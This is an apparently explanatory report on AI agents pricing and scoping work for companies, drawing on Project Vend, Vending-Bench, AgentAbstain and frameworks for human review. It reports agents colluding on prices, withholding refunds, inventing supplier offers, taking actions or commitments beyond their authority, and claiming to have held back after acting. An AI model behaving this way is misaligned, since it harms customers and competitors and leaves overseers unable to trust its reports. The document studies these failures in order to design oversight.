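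These customers were unusual because they worked for an AI company and enjoyed trying to trick the shopkeeper. Sonnet 3.7 is also an old model now. Anthropic suspected that Claude's training as a helpful assistant had made it too willing to grant requests, and that better tools and instructions would help.

### Project Vend: procedures and an AI supervisor

Anthropic tested that idea in a second phase of *Project Vend*, which it described in December 2025. It replaced the model with Claude Sonnet 4.0 and later 4.5. Claudius could now always see what it had paid for its stock, and it had a web browser for comparing suppliers. It also had instructions to check the price and delivery time with its research tools before replying to a customer's request for a new product. Its quotes rose, its delivery estimates got longer, and weeks with a loss largely disappeared.

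Anthropic also gave Claudius a boss, an AI "CEO" named Seymour Cash. Cash set sales targets and announced that every financial decision needed its approval and that nothing should sell at a margin under 50%. After Anthropic added Cash, the number of discounts fell by about 80%, and Claudius gave away half as many items.

The supervisor succeeded by those two measures. But Claudius also asked Cash for permission to treat customers leniently, and Cash refused more than 100 of these requests and approved about eight times as many. Refunds tripled and store credits doubled. A 25% discount on a $3 drink costs the shop 75 cents, whereas a refund costs the full $3. Anthropic suggests that the shop may have started making money despite Cash, its CEO, but doesn't give enough detail to calculate the total cost of this leniency.

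Anthropic gives more credit to the procedures, probably because they provided information Claudius had been missing. A supplier's price can show that a quote is too low even when the agent is inclined to be generous. Cash ran on the same underlying model as Claudius and shared many of its blind spots. Two reviewers who each miss 10% of bad discounts will together miss only 1% if their mistakes are independent, but still 10% if they miss exactly the same ones.

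Anthropic's judgement that the procedures made the difference is plausible, but the experiment can't prove it. Anthropic also changed the models, tools and instructions as it went along and opened more machines, without clearly separating the phases. Staff also grew tired of pressing for deals.

Anthropic never gave Claudius a payment interface, so the agent always had to check with a human before buying anything. It could still offer customers low prices without asking a person. This protected the shop's spending much better than its income. A company that puts a human in charge of payments but lets an agent grant discounts has the same gap. In the second phase, employees were still trying to buy gold bars below market value, and reporters at the Wall Street Journal, whom Anthropic invited to test the system, found ways to get things for free. (Claudius also got into trouble over contracts,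 hiring and delivery dates, which have more to do with scope than price.)

### Project Deal: losing a negotiation without noticing

In Project Vend, people knew when they had talked the agent into a bargain, but Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) describes negotiations where agents acted for both sides. In December 2025, 69 Anthropic employees, each with a budget of $100, told Claude in short interviews what they wanted to buy and sell. Their agents then posted listings on Slack and haggled without consulting them. The agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000, and the employees actually handed over the goods.

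Anthropic ran the market four times in parallel, although only one run counted. In two of the runs, including the real one, every agent used Claude Opus 4.5, then the company's strongest model. In the other two, each participant had a 50% chance of getting Claude Haiku 4.5, its smallest. Anthropic could then compare prices for the same item when different models handled the sale. An Opus seller got $2.68 more on average than a Haiku seller, and an Opus buyer paid $2.45 less than a Haiku buyer. In the most striking case, the same buyer paid $65 for a broken folding bike when the seller's agent was Opus and $38 when it was Haiku.

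Those gaps are small in dollars, but they come to about 13% and 12% of the average price, which was only $20.05. If a customer with a stronger agent got 12% off the software firm's $18,000 quote, the firm would lose $2,160, or 40% of its margin. The effect on a real quote might be much smaller, since business software, unlike a second-hand bike, usually has a list price. The sample was also small, and the participants had volunteered.

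The participants with weaker agents didn't seem to notice the disadvantage. On a seven-point scale where 4 meant fair to both sides, people rated the Opus deals 4.05 and the Haiku deals 4.06. Twenty-eight people had Opus in one mixed run and Haiku in the other. When they ranked the results without knowing which model had produced them, 17 preferred the Opus results and 11 preferred the Haiku results, a split that could easily be chance. A company therefore can't rely on complaints, or on its own sense of a fair deal, to find out that its agent is being outbargained. It would have to compare the agent's prices with costs or with what similar customers paid.

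Telling an agent to bargain hard made no measurable difference. Sellers who asked for aggressive tactics got about $6 more per item, but almost entirely because they had named higher asking prices in their interviews. This suggests that telling an agent to "protect our margin" is less effective than giving it a specific number, though Anthropic cites other research in which prompting did affect results.

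### Vending-Bench: rewarding profit and nothing else

Claudius gave too much away. Newer models in Andon Labs' simulations, working for simulated customers, have tended to make the opposite mistake.

In Vending-Bench 2, an agent runs a simulated vending machine for a simulated year. It orders stock, sets prices, receives refund requests and bargains with suppliers, some of whom are dishonest. According to Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, the score is the agent's bank balance at the end of the year, averaged over five runs. Paying a refund lowers the score, which includes no reward for treating customers fairly. In a competitive version called the Arena, several agents run machines at the same location and can email, trade with and pay each other. An online profile titled *Andon Labs* quotes the instructions for one Arena test, which threatened the less profitable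 agents with shutdown.

Claude Opus 4.6 started the solo test with $500 and finished with an average of about $8,017 in February 2026. Claude World reports that the model listed "Refund Avoidance" among its successful strategies in its review of the year. In the Arena, it also organised a price-fixing cartel with all three of its rivals. Inc. describes a case in which the model offered a customer a $3.50 refund and then decided not to pay it. Andon Labs later found similar conduct in Opus 4.7 and in Mythos Preview, another Claude model.

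Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (May 2026) reports that the company found none of the earlier deception and that Opus 4.8 fixed prices less often, though it still did so sometimes. In one run, the model reasoned that the simulation didn't prohibit price coordination, agreed to a rival's proposal and raised the prices of its main drinks by about 34%.

Opus 4.8 also earned much less than earlier models. The failures that Andon Labs describes don't show that honesty reduced its earnings, because they had nothing to do with paying refunds or refusing to collude. The model sent about thirty times as much money to fraudulent suppliers as Opus 4.7 had, often left its machine mostly empty and refused to lower the price of an overpriced Coke even after sales stopped.

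The improvement in conduct didn't last. Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* (June 2026) reports that Claude Fable 5 was the only model to initiate price agreements in five Arena runs. Opus 4.8 accepted some of its invitations, while OpenAI's GPT-5.5 accepted none. In other business simulations, Fable 5 formed cartels in 9 of 12 runs and Opus 4.8 in 4 of 12. With so few runs, a gap that wide would turn up about one time in ten even if the two models were equally prone to collude. More worrying, Fable 5 called price-fixing "unethical and illegal, even in a simulation", but later in the same run considered presenting a price agreement as "market stabilization".

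In July, Opus 5 set a record of $11,181.87 in the solo test, according to TechFeed, a Japanese technology site. Some English-language reports mistakenly give that figure for the Arena, where Opus 5 came second with about $7,000, behind OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol with about $7,400 and ahead of Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 with about $3,200. Andon Labs found that Opus 5 invented competing offers to get better terms from suppliers and broke 11 truces with its rivals, compared with two for GPT and one for Kimi, according to TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* (2026).

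Opus 5 paid its customers $8.54 in refunds over six Arena runs, while GPT-5.6 Sol paid $655 and still won. If both totals cover the same six runs, Opus 5 saved about $108 per run by refunding less, or roughly 1.5% of its final balance. That is a small gain for ignoring customers who may have been owed money, and a real shop would lose it once those customers started disputing charges and writing reviews.

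### What a simulation like this can show

Andon Labs' results are poor evidence of how often a deployed agent would cheat. The models often identified the setting as a simulation, and some reasoned that no real person would suffer. The agents could report misconduct to a management address, but it only sent an automatic reply saying that the report "may or may not be acted upon". A real company would normally care about refunds and lawsuits, and would mention at least some of these concerns in its instructions. The tests also included no human competitors, so they can't show whether a person with the same goal and lack of supervision would have behaved any better.

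They do show that an agent may break a rule that nobody gave it. Opus 4.8 looked for a ban on coordination, found none and went ahead. A company could cause the same problem by telling a pricing agent to maximise revenue and assuming that the other rules are obvious. Several of the models recognised that price-fixing was wrong or illegal and did it anyway, so testing whether an agent knows the rules does not show whether it will follow them.

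The results also give companies a reason to be careful about upgrades. Between February and July, Claude's conduct in these tests got better and then worse, and its earnings didn't follow the same pattern. A firm that had carefully tested a pricing agent built on Opus 4.8 could have made it more collusive just by switching to the newer Fable 5.

Project Vend and Vending-Bench both told agents to make money, but Claudius, the Project Vend agent, gave away the stock, while agents in Vending-Bench refused to refund a few dollars. The agents ran on different models and were under different pressures. Claudius dealt with real people who kept asking, and the Arena agents dealt with rivals and a score. The prices in both cases didn't reflect a policy that a company had thought about and would want to defend to its customers.

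### Why price agreements are the owner's problem

In the July Arena, the agents bought drinks at $1.50 a bottle. GPT-5.6 Sol proposed that none of them sell for less than $2.15, and when the others agreed, it cut its own price to $2.14. Reece (2026) quotes TechCrunch's account of the episode and advises readers not to make their AI the CEO yet.

The same deal between real companies could be a crime. The Sherman Act, the main American competition statute, prohibits competitors from agreeing on prices. The agreement itself is the offence, so Sol's owner could not use the fact that Sol broke the deal immediately as a defence. According to TechRepublic, Opus 5 noted that price-fixing might violate the Sherman Act but later proposed price floors and dividing up products between rivals.

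The agent's owner would be held responsible for the collusion, since an agent can't pay a fine or go to prison. Courts might have difficulty deciding whether two companies had "agreed" if no employee on either side knew about it. But a company would be unwise to rely on that argument, since American law tends to treat the agent as the company's instrument. The agent would also have left prosecutors clear written evidence, since Opus 4.8 wrote that it had "confirmed the collusion with both parties".

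The agents in the Arena colluded by email. A pricing agent that can't contact competitors can't make this kind of agreement, so the simplest precaution is to restrict whom it can write to. This may not be enough on a marketplace where agents trade with anyone who joins. A company that lets its agent negotiate there should at least tell it not to discuss prices with competitors, and read some of its messages.

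### Why airlines and shops can let software set prices

Software has set prices for decades without a person approving each one. An airline's system changes fares constantly, and a supermarket's may mark down sandwiches every evening. If companies can trust software with millions of prices, it seems odd to require a person to approve a $12,000 quote.

But these systems mostly apply rules that people have already approved. An airline typically sets a range of fares for a route, and its software decides how many seats to sell at each. The price can depend on the date and on how full the plane is, but a passenger can't lower it by pleading for a discount. Claudius lacked this protection because it decided what to charge using the same messages in which customers asked for discounts.

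A rule can also set a limit that the software enforces. If the firm wants a margin of at least *m* on a product that costs *c*, its lowest price is *c* / (1 − *m*). For a 20% margin on the feature that costs $12,600, the lowest price is $15,750, and the quoting system can reject anything lower. Seymour Cash's 50% minimum margin would have required prices of at least twice each item's cost, but it was only a message from one agent to another, and Cash could grant exceptions.

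Pricing rules are much easier to test before customers see them than a negotiating agent is. If the firm sells 200 products to five types of customer at four order sizes, it has 4,000 prices, and a program can check them all against cost in seconds, but nobody can check every conversation an agent might have. A rule also gives the same price to customers whose circumstances are the same, so the firm can explain a difference in price by pointing to the circumstance that caused it.

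Rule-based pricing can still go wrong. Suppose one shop always charges 5% more than a rival, and the rival always charges 2% less than the first shop. Each round of changes multiplies the price by 1.05 × 0.98, or 1.029, so the price doubles after about 24 rounds unless someone has set a ceiling. If a cost figure is wrong, every order priced from it will be wrong too. Competitors who agree to use the same pricing rule are still price fixing.

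A strict rule also loses some good sales. The $15,750 floor rules out a sale to a customer willing to pay $15,000, even though the firm would make $2,400 on it. A cost-based formula would probably have charged far less than $100 for the Irn-Bru. Somebody should be able to make exceptions, and a salesperson who knows how badly the firm needs the work and which other customers will hear about the exception would be a good choice. TechRepublic recommends human review of price changes above a set level of risk or value, which would leave ordinary orders to the rule.

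An agent can work within such a system without choosing a price. The software firm's agent could read the customer's email, identify the feature and get its price from a pricing tool, and the mail system could block any quote that didn't match the tool's price. The old $12,000 figure would then never reach the customer. But if the firm also sold a simpler export feature for $12,000, and the agent picked that one by mistake, the quote would pass every price check and still promise the customer the wrong feature.

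## Scope: deciding what the customer will get

Anyone at the software firm with a price list can see that $12,000 is wrong as soon as they open the agent's email, but to find out that two weeks is wrong, they have to ask the engineers or wait two weeks. Mistakes in scope therefore tend to surface late, after the customer has made plans.

### The parts of a scope decision

Somebody who scopes the data-export feature properly has five things to settle. The agent's email dealt with two of them, both vaguely.

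| Part | What somebody has to decide | What the agent wrote |
|---|---|---|
| Deliverables | Which records the customer can export, in what format, and whether by hand or automatically every night | "a data-export feature" |
| Exclusions | What the price does not cover, such as attachments, archived records or training | nothing |
| Dates | When the two weeks start, and whether they end with a test version or a working one | "in two weeks" |
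| Acceptance conditions | How both sides will know the work is finished, for example that 100,000 exported records open correctly in the customer's reporting software | nothing |
| Changes | Who may ask for something different, who approves it, and what happens to the price and date | nothing |

Exclusions are easy to forget because customers don't ask for them. An agent can answer every point in a customer's request and still not say what the work excludes. Without acceptance conditions, the work isn't finished until the customer decides they are satisfied.

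A mail system can block a quote that doesn't match the price list, but a custom job has no equivalent list of correct scopes. A program can check that somebody has filled in the exclusions, but it can't easily check whether they are the right ones.

### From a promise to a dispute

Suppose the customer accepts on Monday 1 June and the firm decides to honour the $12,000. The engineers first hear about the feature two days later. The only engineer who knows the export code is busy, so the firm asks the customer for an extra week. The customer agrees reluctantly, because it has told its own clients to expect exports by the end of the month.

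On 22 June the firm delivers a button that saves the customer's current records as a spreadsheet. The customer asks where the attachments and archived records are. The firm responds with a change request (a written proposal to alter the agreed scope) for an extra $6,000 and two more weeks. The customer replies that it ordered a data export, that attachments are data and that it won't pay twice.

Both sides have a reasonable position. The firm has built several exports and never included attachments at the standard price, but the customer doesn't know about those projects. A court would probably ask what a reasonable reader would have understood by "a data-export feature", and the firm did not explicitly exclude attachments.

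Suppose the extra work costs the firm $4,000. The feature already costs $12,600 to build and support, so doing the extra work without charging for it would raise the loss on this sale from $600 to $4,600. Even at the correct price of $18,000, the extra work would cut the profit from $5,400 to $1,400. If the firm refuses, the customer may withhold the $12,000, and the customer's clients still won't have complete exports by the end of June.

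On 1 June, one question about attachments could have prevented the argument. By 22 June, even a full refund wouldn't help the customer much, because they are unlikely to find another supplier who can build the feature in eight days. The delay also gives the agent time to repeat its mistake. If it sends ten such quotes a week, it will have sent about 20 before the first falls due.

### What an agent doesn't know when it scopes work

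Some of what the agent needed was probably never in the firm's systems. A salesperson may remember that this customer argued about attachments on its last project and settled it by phone. People seldom write in a customer's file that it interprets every promise broadly, partly because the customer might see the note.

The agent also needs to know who is free to do the work. A calendar may show an empty fortnight for an engineer who is about to go on leave, or who has never worked on the export code. Even with a perfect calendar, an agent that handles each email separately can promise the same engineer's time to several customers. Unlike an $18,000 price, which the firm can quote to a hundred customers, an engineer's fortnight is used up once the firm sells it. If three customers each need eight of her ten working days, each promise looks fine alone, but the firm can keep only one of them.

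The firm would also prefer to refuse some work. It may avoid one-off features because somebody has to maintain them for years, or a certain type of client because the last one took up half the support team. Companies keep much better records of the jobs they accepted than of those they turned down in conversation. An agent that searches past projects to see whether the firm builds custom exports will find the accepted ones and may conclude that the firm always agrees to build them.

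A company can give an agent some of the knowledge it lacks by reserving engineers' time whenever it sends a quote and by writing down what it doesn't do. Human salespeople don't always have this knowledge either. One who earns commission may promise delivery in two weeks without asking the engineers, though a colleague can at least complain to them in person.

### Delivery times and onions at Project Vend

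In the first phase of Project Vend, Anthropic found that Claudius, the agent that ran its office shop and lost money on its prices, also gave over-optimistic delivery times when asked for new products. After the company prompted it to check with its research tools first, it quoted longer, more realistic waits. Anthropic doesn't report how many deliveries were late, so the size of the improvement is unclear, but the change suggests that some bad promises come from a missing step that a company can add.

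An agent can check a delivery time because it knows delivery times vary, but adding a check for a problem nobody has thought of is much harder. One of Anthropic's engineers asked Claudius to consider a contract for a large quantity of onions in January at a price fixed in advance. Neither Claudius nor its AI supervisor, Seymour Cash, objected. Cash proposed 400 pounds at $0.65 a pound, or $260. The engineer would buy the onions directly in January, and the two sides would settle the difference between $0.65 and the actual price.

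Under Cash's version, the shop wouldn't have supplied any onions, but it would have owed the engineer $140 if the price had risen to $1. The snack shop was about to start selling protection against changes in onion prices, and its supervisor thought the model might work for other bulk goods too.

Another employee then pointed out that the Onion Futures Act, an American law from 1958, bans contracts of this kind, and Cash cancelled the plan, which it had called "brilliant". Most human shopkeepers wouldn't have known about the law either, but many would have found the request strange enough to ask somebody before agreeing.

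### AgentAbstain: whether agents stop when they should

The onion contract is a single anecdote from an experiment with older models. *AGENTABSTAIN* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) is a larger test of whether agents hold back when they should. It uses 263 pairs of tasks. In one task of each pair, the agent has everything it needs and should go ahead. The other task is the same except for one change to the request, the stored data or the tools that makes going ahead wrong, so the agent should refuse or ask for clarification.

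Two test cases based on the software firm might use the same customer email. In one, the engineers' calendar shows a free fortnight, so a good agent would offer the date. In the other, the calendar contradicts the project plan, so the agent would ask somebody.

An agent passes a pair only if it gets both tasks right, so it can't earn a high score through caution alone. An agent that always acts or always refuses scores zero, and one that chooses at random can expect at most 25%.

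The 17 models averaged 45.7%. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored highest at 59.5%, followed by Claude Opus 4.7 at 59.4%. The models handled 80.6% of the tasks correctly when they should have acted, but only 59.1% when they should have stopped. Stopping rates ranged from 43.6% for Gemini 3 Flash to 79% for Opus 4.7, but Opus 4.7 also failed nearly a quarter of the tasks it should have completed.

Models did best when they lacked a necessary tool, passing 67% of those pairs, and worst when two pieces of evidence disagreed, passing 28%. When a request contained conflicting constraints, they stopped only 41% of the time. Scoping custom work involves many contradictions and missing details but relatively few missing tools, so the overall average may overstate how well an agent would do it.

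More information wouldn't necessarily solve this. In some tasks, the problem only became visible once the agent started using its tools. In 74% of the failures on these tasks, the agent received the warning sign in a tool's output and went ahead anyway. The software firm could connect its agent to the engineers' calendar, and the agent could still make a promise that contradicts it. The models also weren't noticeably more careful when a task involved changing something. They refused or asked in 63% of those cases, compared with 62% when they only had to produce a report.

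In 115 runs, or 2.6% of those where the agent should have stopped, it acted and then claimed it had held back. Seven models cancelled a flight before pointing out that the customer's instructions for rebooking contradicted each other. GPT-5.1 did something like this in about one in ten runs where it should have left the records alone. In the software firm, the agent would email the two-week promise and then tell the sales manager that it was waiting for the engineers, so the manager would have no reason to call the customer. A company that wants to know what its agent has promised should therefore check the sent messages rather than rely on the agent's summary.

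Liu and colleagues ran each task only once per model. AI systems generated the tasks, although human reviewers judged 94% to 98% of a sample to be well designed. The newest models tested were GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7, so the figures may understate what Claude Fable 5 or GPT-6 Astra can do. Newer Claude and Gemini models were better at stopping than their predecessors, but newer models in the GPT-5 and DeepSeek families got better at acting and worse at stopping.

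### Remote Labor Index: whether agents can deliver what a client ordered

A company that lets an agent promise work may also expect agents to do it. *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) introduced a test of whether they can. The test consists of 240 real freelance projects in 23 fields, worth more than $140,000 in total, according to Epoch AI's *Remote Labor Index* page. Human evaluators compare the agent's work on each project with what a paid professional delivered and judge whether a client would accept it.

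In October 2025, the best agent succeeded on 2.5% of the projects. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, first published in July 2026, reports 15.8% for Claude Fable 5, 8.3% for Opus 4.8 and 6.3% for GPT-5.5. (新智元's *AI打工大排行* (2026), a Chinese news report, gives an earlier figure of 16.1% for Fable 5, based on only 218 projects.) Some of the rise comes from better software around the models, and Fable 5 had a budget of up to $150 per project, compared with $50 for the others. Still, a sixfold increase in under a year is fast, and these results predate Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra.

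The software firm shouldn't read 15.8% as its chance of delivering a data export, because many of the projects involve video, architecture or 3D design, and agents are generally better at code. It also shouldn't assume that a small job is safe. The Center for AI Safety found that agents were no less successful on jobs that take a professional longer. They couldn't do some quick jobs, such as transcribing music, but finished in minutes some jobs that take a person hours, so an agent that estimates its chances from the length of a job would often be wrong.

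AI systems are also poor judges of whether work is good enough. The Center built an automated evaluator and adjusted it until it agreed with people about older models. It then accepted 18.8% of Opus 4.8's work, more than twice the share that human evaluators accepted. For GPT-5.5, it accepted nearly three times as much as they did. In one project, GPT-5.5 used an image generator to make an attractive picture of a redesigned bathroom, but the 3D model it supplied was crude and untextured. A client who had asked only for a picture might have accepted the work, but one whose acceptance conditions required a usable 3D model would have found the problem as soon as they opened the file.

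Each project came with a brief and the necessary files, so somebody had already done most of the scoping. *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* (Brand and Burnham, 2026) argues that high scores on such well-defined tasks would not show that agents can do a whole job. Epoch AI has since tested models on its own staff's work, where the models had to gather more of the context themselves. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports average scores of 65% for the leading models, Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra. That is impressive, but work that is only two-thirds complete would probably not satisfy a customer.

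### How exceeding a remit can widen the scope

An agent's remit is what its owner permits it to do, whereas scope is what the owner has agreed to deliver to a customer. The software firm's agent may be within its remit when it quotes for a feature and still promise a date that nobody can meet. It may also exceed its remit without affecting any customer, for example by reading a personnel file. Both problems occur when the agent offers something it had no permission to offer and the customer accepts.

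In January 2026, Sebastian Heyneman, the founder of a small San Francisco start-up, wanted to speak at the World Economic Forum in Davos and asked his agent to arrange it overnight. The Star's *AI agents* (2026), a reprint of a New York Times article, describes how the agent found people connected with the event, texted them and negotiated at length with a businessman in Switzerland. It got a result, but against Heyneman's instructions it also agreed to a corporate sponsorship for 24,000 Swiss francs, about $31,000.

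Heyneman couldn't pay. The organisers threatened to bar him, and he ended up paying nearly €4,000 (about $4,600) to attend. Reports that the agent cost him $31,000 are therefore wrong. The article mentions no signed contract, court ruling or enforced payment, so it doesn't establish that the agent's agreement was legally binding. The organisers could put pressure on him without going to court because they controlled whether he could attend. A software customer can put similar pressure on a supplier by threatening not to renew.

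Claudius overstepped in a smaller way when it responded to an employee's report of thefts from the shop's fridge by offering them a job as its security officer. The offer was $10 an hour, well below California's minimum wage. Another employee told Claudius that it had no authority to hire anyone, and it replied that the CEO would have to approve the job anyway. If the first employee had accepted and worked for a week, the shop would have had trouble arguing that it owed them no wages.

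Telling an agent to stay within limits is weak protection if it is able to exceed them. In Liu and colleagues' simulations, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 transferred $500 even after writing that the tool for verifying the payment was missing. Three models tried to send $5 million and failed only because the simulated account's balance was too low.

The software firm could face the same problem even if its agent had no payment tool. Suppose the firm allows the agent to quote only for standard features, but the agent offers to move the customer's archive for free to close the sale. The customer hasn't seen the restriction and, under a rule such as apparent authority, may not be bound by it, so the firm might have to do the extra work without charging for it.

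### The case for letting agents draft the scope

An agent can still write the scope. It can read every past contract in the time a salesperson takes to find one. It could discover that six of the firm's last ten export projects led to arguments about attachments, ask this customer whether it needs them, and propose excluding them if it doesn't. It could also point out things that people forget, such as that the draft has no acceptance conditions or that the last ten exports took an average of four weeks.

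The Remote Labor Index offers some support for using a second agent as a checker. The Center for AI Safety found that agents were too optimistic about their own work, so it added a separate agent to check each result against the client's brief and send it back for revision, which improved the results. A similar checker could compare a draft scope with the customer's request. It would be less useful for finding what the customer forgot to mention, and it could miss the same problems as the first agent, as Seymour Cash did with the onions.

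Andrew Lee, whose company Shortwave built the tool behind Heyneman's agent, suggests letting a bot draft any number of emails but checking each one before it is sent. He sells such tools, so he has little reason to exaggerate the need for supervision. Had Heyneman followed this rule, he would have lost the speedy overnight reply but avoided the argument over the sponsorship.

The strongest objection to Lee's rule is that many scopes are standard. The firm could define a basic export that covers only current records, delivers a spreadsheet and takes ten working days, starting from a slot that the calendar reserves automatically. People at the firm decided the scope when they designed this package, so an agent that sells it isn't making that decision. Requiring a salesperson to approve each order would slow down the sale for little benefit, as long as the agent recognises when a customer wants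 something else.

The customer in the invented case wanted something else. A good agent could have asked about attachments on 1 June, estimated the extra work and drafted two versions of the offer. Somebody at the firm would still have had to decide whether to take an engineer off another customer's project to do the extra work.

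## How companies decide which actions need a person

The software firm could have a salesperson read every email before its agent sends it. A careful reader might have stopped the $12,000 quote, but would also have spent much of the day reading emails about delivery times. The simplest rule for choosing which actions a person should review is to compare the cost of a review with the loss it is likely to prevent.

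### When a review pays for itself

Let *p* be the chance that the agent is wrong, *L* the loss if the error reaches the customer, *d* the share of errors that a reviewer catches and *c* the cost of one review. Without a review, the firm expects to lose *p* × *L* on each action. A reviewer prevents a share *d* of that loss, so a review pays when

*p* × *d* × *L* > *c*

Suppose the agent gets 3% of its quotes wrong and each wrong quote costs the firm $6,000. A salesperson who reviews the quotes catches 60% of the wrong ones, and each review takes $25 of the salesperson's time. The average review then saves 0.03 × 0.6 × $6,000, or $108, which is $83 more than it costs. If the agent gets 2% of its delivery updates wrong and each mistake costs $40 in support calls and apologies, the same reviewer saves only 48 cents per message.

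Solving for *p* gives the break-even error rate, *c* / (*d* × *L*). For the quote it is 25 / 3,600, or about 0.69%, so review saves money if the agent gets more than one quote in 144 wrong. A $25 review of a delivery update would lose money even if the agent were wrong every time. If somebody could check an update for $1, the break-even rate would be about 4.2%.

Whether a review is worth its cost depends as much on the reviewer as on the agent. If the salesperson catches only 10% of wrong quotes, a $25 review saves $18. A company can't tell whether its reviews are worthwhile unless it knows what share of errors its reviewers catch.

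An average error rate can also combine types of work with very different error rates. Suppose that 80 of every 100 quotes are for standard products, where the agent errs 0.5% of the time, and 20 are for custom work, where it errs 13% of the time. The overall rate is still 3%. Reviewing all 100 quotes costs $2,500 and saves $10,800. Reviewing only the 20 custom quotes costs $500 and saves $9,360, so the firm is $560 better off if it doesn't review the standard ones.

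### What the formula leaves out

The $6,000 is a typical loss, and a few errors may cost far more. If one wrong quote in 200 leads to a $1 million dispute, the average loss per wrong quote nearly doubles to about $11,000. With a 3% error rate, only about one quote in 6,700 would lead to such a dispute, so a firm that has sent 1,000 quotes has probably never seen one. If a $1 million loss would put the firm out of business, it shouldn't base the decision on the average loss.

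The formula also treats each quote separately. If somebody loads last year's price list by mistake, the agent might send 40 wrong quotes in a week and cost the firm $240,000. A salesperson who catches the first wrong quote can stop the other 39, so that review is worth much more than $108. But a salesperson who finds the old price plausible will probably approve all 40.

Review also delays quotes. Suppose 2% of customers buy elsewhere while a quote waits overnight for approval. The firm makes $5,400 on each sale at the correct price, so the delay costs it $108 per quote, exactly what the review saves.

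The formula's most troubling omission is the customer's loss. *L* covers only the firm's loss, and if the agent quotes $24,000 for the $18,000 feature and the customer pays, the firm gains $6,000. Under the formula alone, the firm would have no reason to look for overcharges until customers started finding them. A firm that wants to treat its customers fairly has to count their losses as well as its own.

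### Rules that companies can apply in advance

A company launching an agent doesn't yet know *p*, because measuring it takes many cases. Most published rules therefore rely on what people can judge beforehand, such as the kind of action and whether it is reversible.

Roitman (2026), in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI*, gives one of the shortest rules. The agent escalates if its chance of success is below a threshold, if the action is irreversible, or if the cost exceeds what the agent may spend alone. Roitman's examples of irreversible actions include sending emails, so the quote and every delivery update have to wait for a person. Any one of the three conditions is enough, so emails would need approval even if the agent never made a mistake. As in Anthropic's office shop, a spending limit wouldn't stop the agent from offering too low a price.

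AWS's *AGENTSEC04-BP02 Human-in-the-loop for critical decisions*, guidance from Amazon's cloud business, sorts actions into tiers. An agent may read data without approval, a low-risk change needs one reviewer, and financial transactions, deletions and external communications need stricter approval, possibly from several reviewers. AWS advises having an ordinary program with fixed rules make the final classification, rather than a language model that reads the same untrusted material as the agent. A customer could write "this is routine and needs no approval" in an email, and the model might classify the action as routine. AWS also lets a reviewer approve a narrow pattern once, such as a particular command, so that later matching actions can go ahead. Riskier actions either don't qualify or need periodic reapproval.

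The *AI Decision Matrix* sorts decisions by risk and ambiguity. Ambiguity is low when the data clearly determine the answer. Sebastian, Weill and colleagues (2026) drew up the matrix in *Designing Decision Rights for AI* after 30 interviews with 27 executives at nine companies.

| | Low risk | High risk |
|---|---|---|
| **Low ambiguity** | Routine: automate, and have a person watch for patterns | Consequential: automate within strict limits, and have people handle exceptions |
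| **High ambiguity** | Exploratory: let people experiment with AI | Strategic: people lead, and AI supplies analysis |

One NZ, a telecoms company in New Zealand, had more than fifty agents at work in early 2026. Its agents resolve over 60% of the questions customers ask in its app. One NZ decided that it must never get a customer's price wrong, and it uses that rule to choose which customer interactions need a person. It also starts each agent with a small group of customers before offering it to more.

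IMDA, the Singapore regulator, defines risk by likelihood and impact, much like *p* and *L*. Its framework recommends approval before an agent sends communications, takes actions that may trigger liability, or does something unusual, such as choosing a delivery route twice as long as the median. A firm could apply the same idea to prices by holding back any quote far below the list price, which would have caught the $12,000 quote.

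One of IMDA's case studies describes Dayos, a company that replaced its own IT ticketing system with an agent. Dayos scored each type of ticket by how bad a mistake would be, whether anyone could undo it and whether a person could realistically review it. The agent handles 60% of tickets alone, including password resets, and a reviewer audits a sample every two weeks. For another 30%, it proposes a fix that an engineer must approve. Dayos keeps the agent out of the last 10% altogether, including security changes, an option that most of the other rules lack. These are internal tickets, so a mistake usually affects a colleague rather than a customer.

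OpenAI advises companies to rate the risk of each tool an agent can use, according to *OpenAI Agent Design Patterns*, a summary of its advice to developers. Each tool is rated low, medium or high risk based on its access, its financial impact and whether its actions can be reversed, and the agent pauses before a high-risk call such as a large refund. This is easy to enforce, but an email tool has the same rating whether it sends a delivery update or a $12,000 quote. To treat them differently, the company would have to build a separate tool for sending quotes.

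### The same quote under each rule

| Rule | The $12,000 quote | A delivery update |
|---|---|---|
| Cost formula | A person reviews it | The agent sends it |
| Roitman | A person approves it, because nobody can unsend an email | A person approves it, for the same reason |
| AWS | It needs stricter approval than a low-risk change | The same, unless a reviewer has approved a fixed template |
| Sebastian and colleagues | The agent may handle the price within strict limits, but the two-week date needs a person | The agent sends it |
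| IMDA | A person approves it, because it may trigger liability | A person approves it, if the firm applies the advice on communications literally |
| *OpenAI Agent Design Patterns* | It depends on how the firm rated the email tool | The same as for the quote, if both use one tool |

Most of these rules would have stopped the bad quote, but they disagree about nearly all the other actions. A rule based on irreversibility alone would have a person review every delivery update because it can't be unsent, although a mistake costs only $40. Even at $1 per review, a firm that sends 500 updates a day would spend $500 a day to save $240.

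The rules also give different results for a correct quote. Suppose the agent gets a price of $18,000 from a pricing tool, offers the standard export package and copies the delivery date from a reserved slot in the calendar. Under the matrix, this would be a well-defined decision that the agent can carry out within limits. Under the cost formula, the agent could send the quote without approval once errors fell below 0.69%. Under Roitman's rule, a person would have to approve it indefinitely.

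The matrix also fits the two-week promise poorly. The date is ambiguous and a mistake is costly, which puts the promise in the strategic corner, but that corner is meant for decisions that affect a whole organisation, such as how to manage power use across a phone network. A salesperson who can ask an engineer can handle a promise about one customer's data export without a meeting of executives.

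### Why an agent's confidence is a poor guide

A sample prompt in Roitman's book has the agent escalate when its confidence falls below a threshold. This rule picks out doubtful quotes only if the agent is less confident when it is wrong. The agent that copied the old $12,000 price would probably have been confident, because nothing it had read suggested that the price was out of date.

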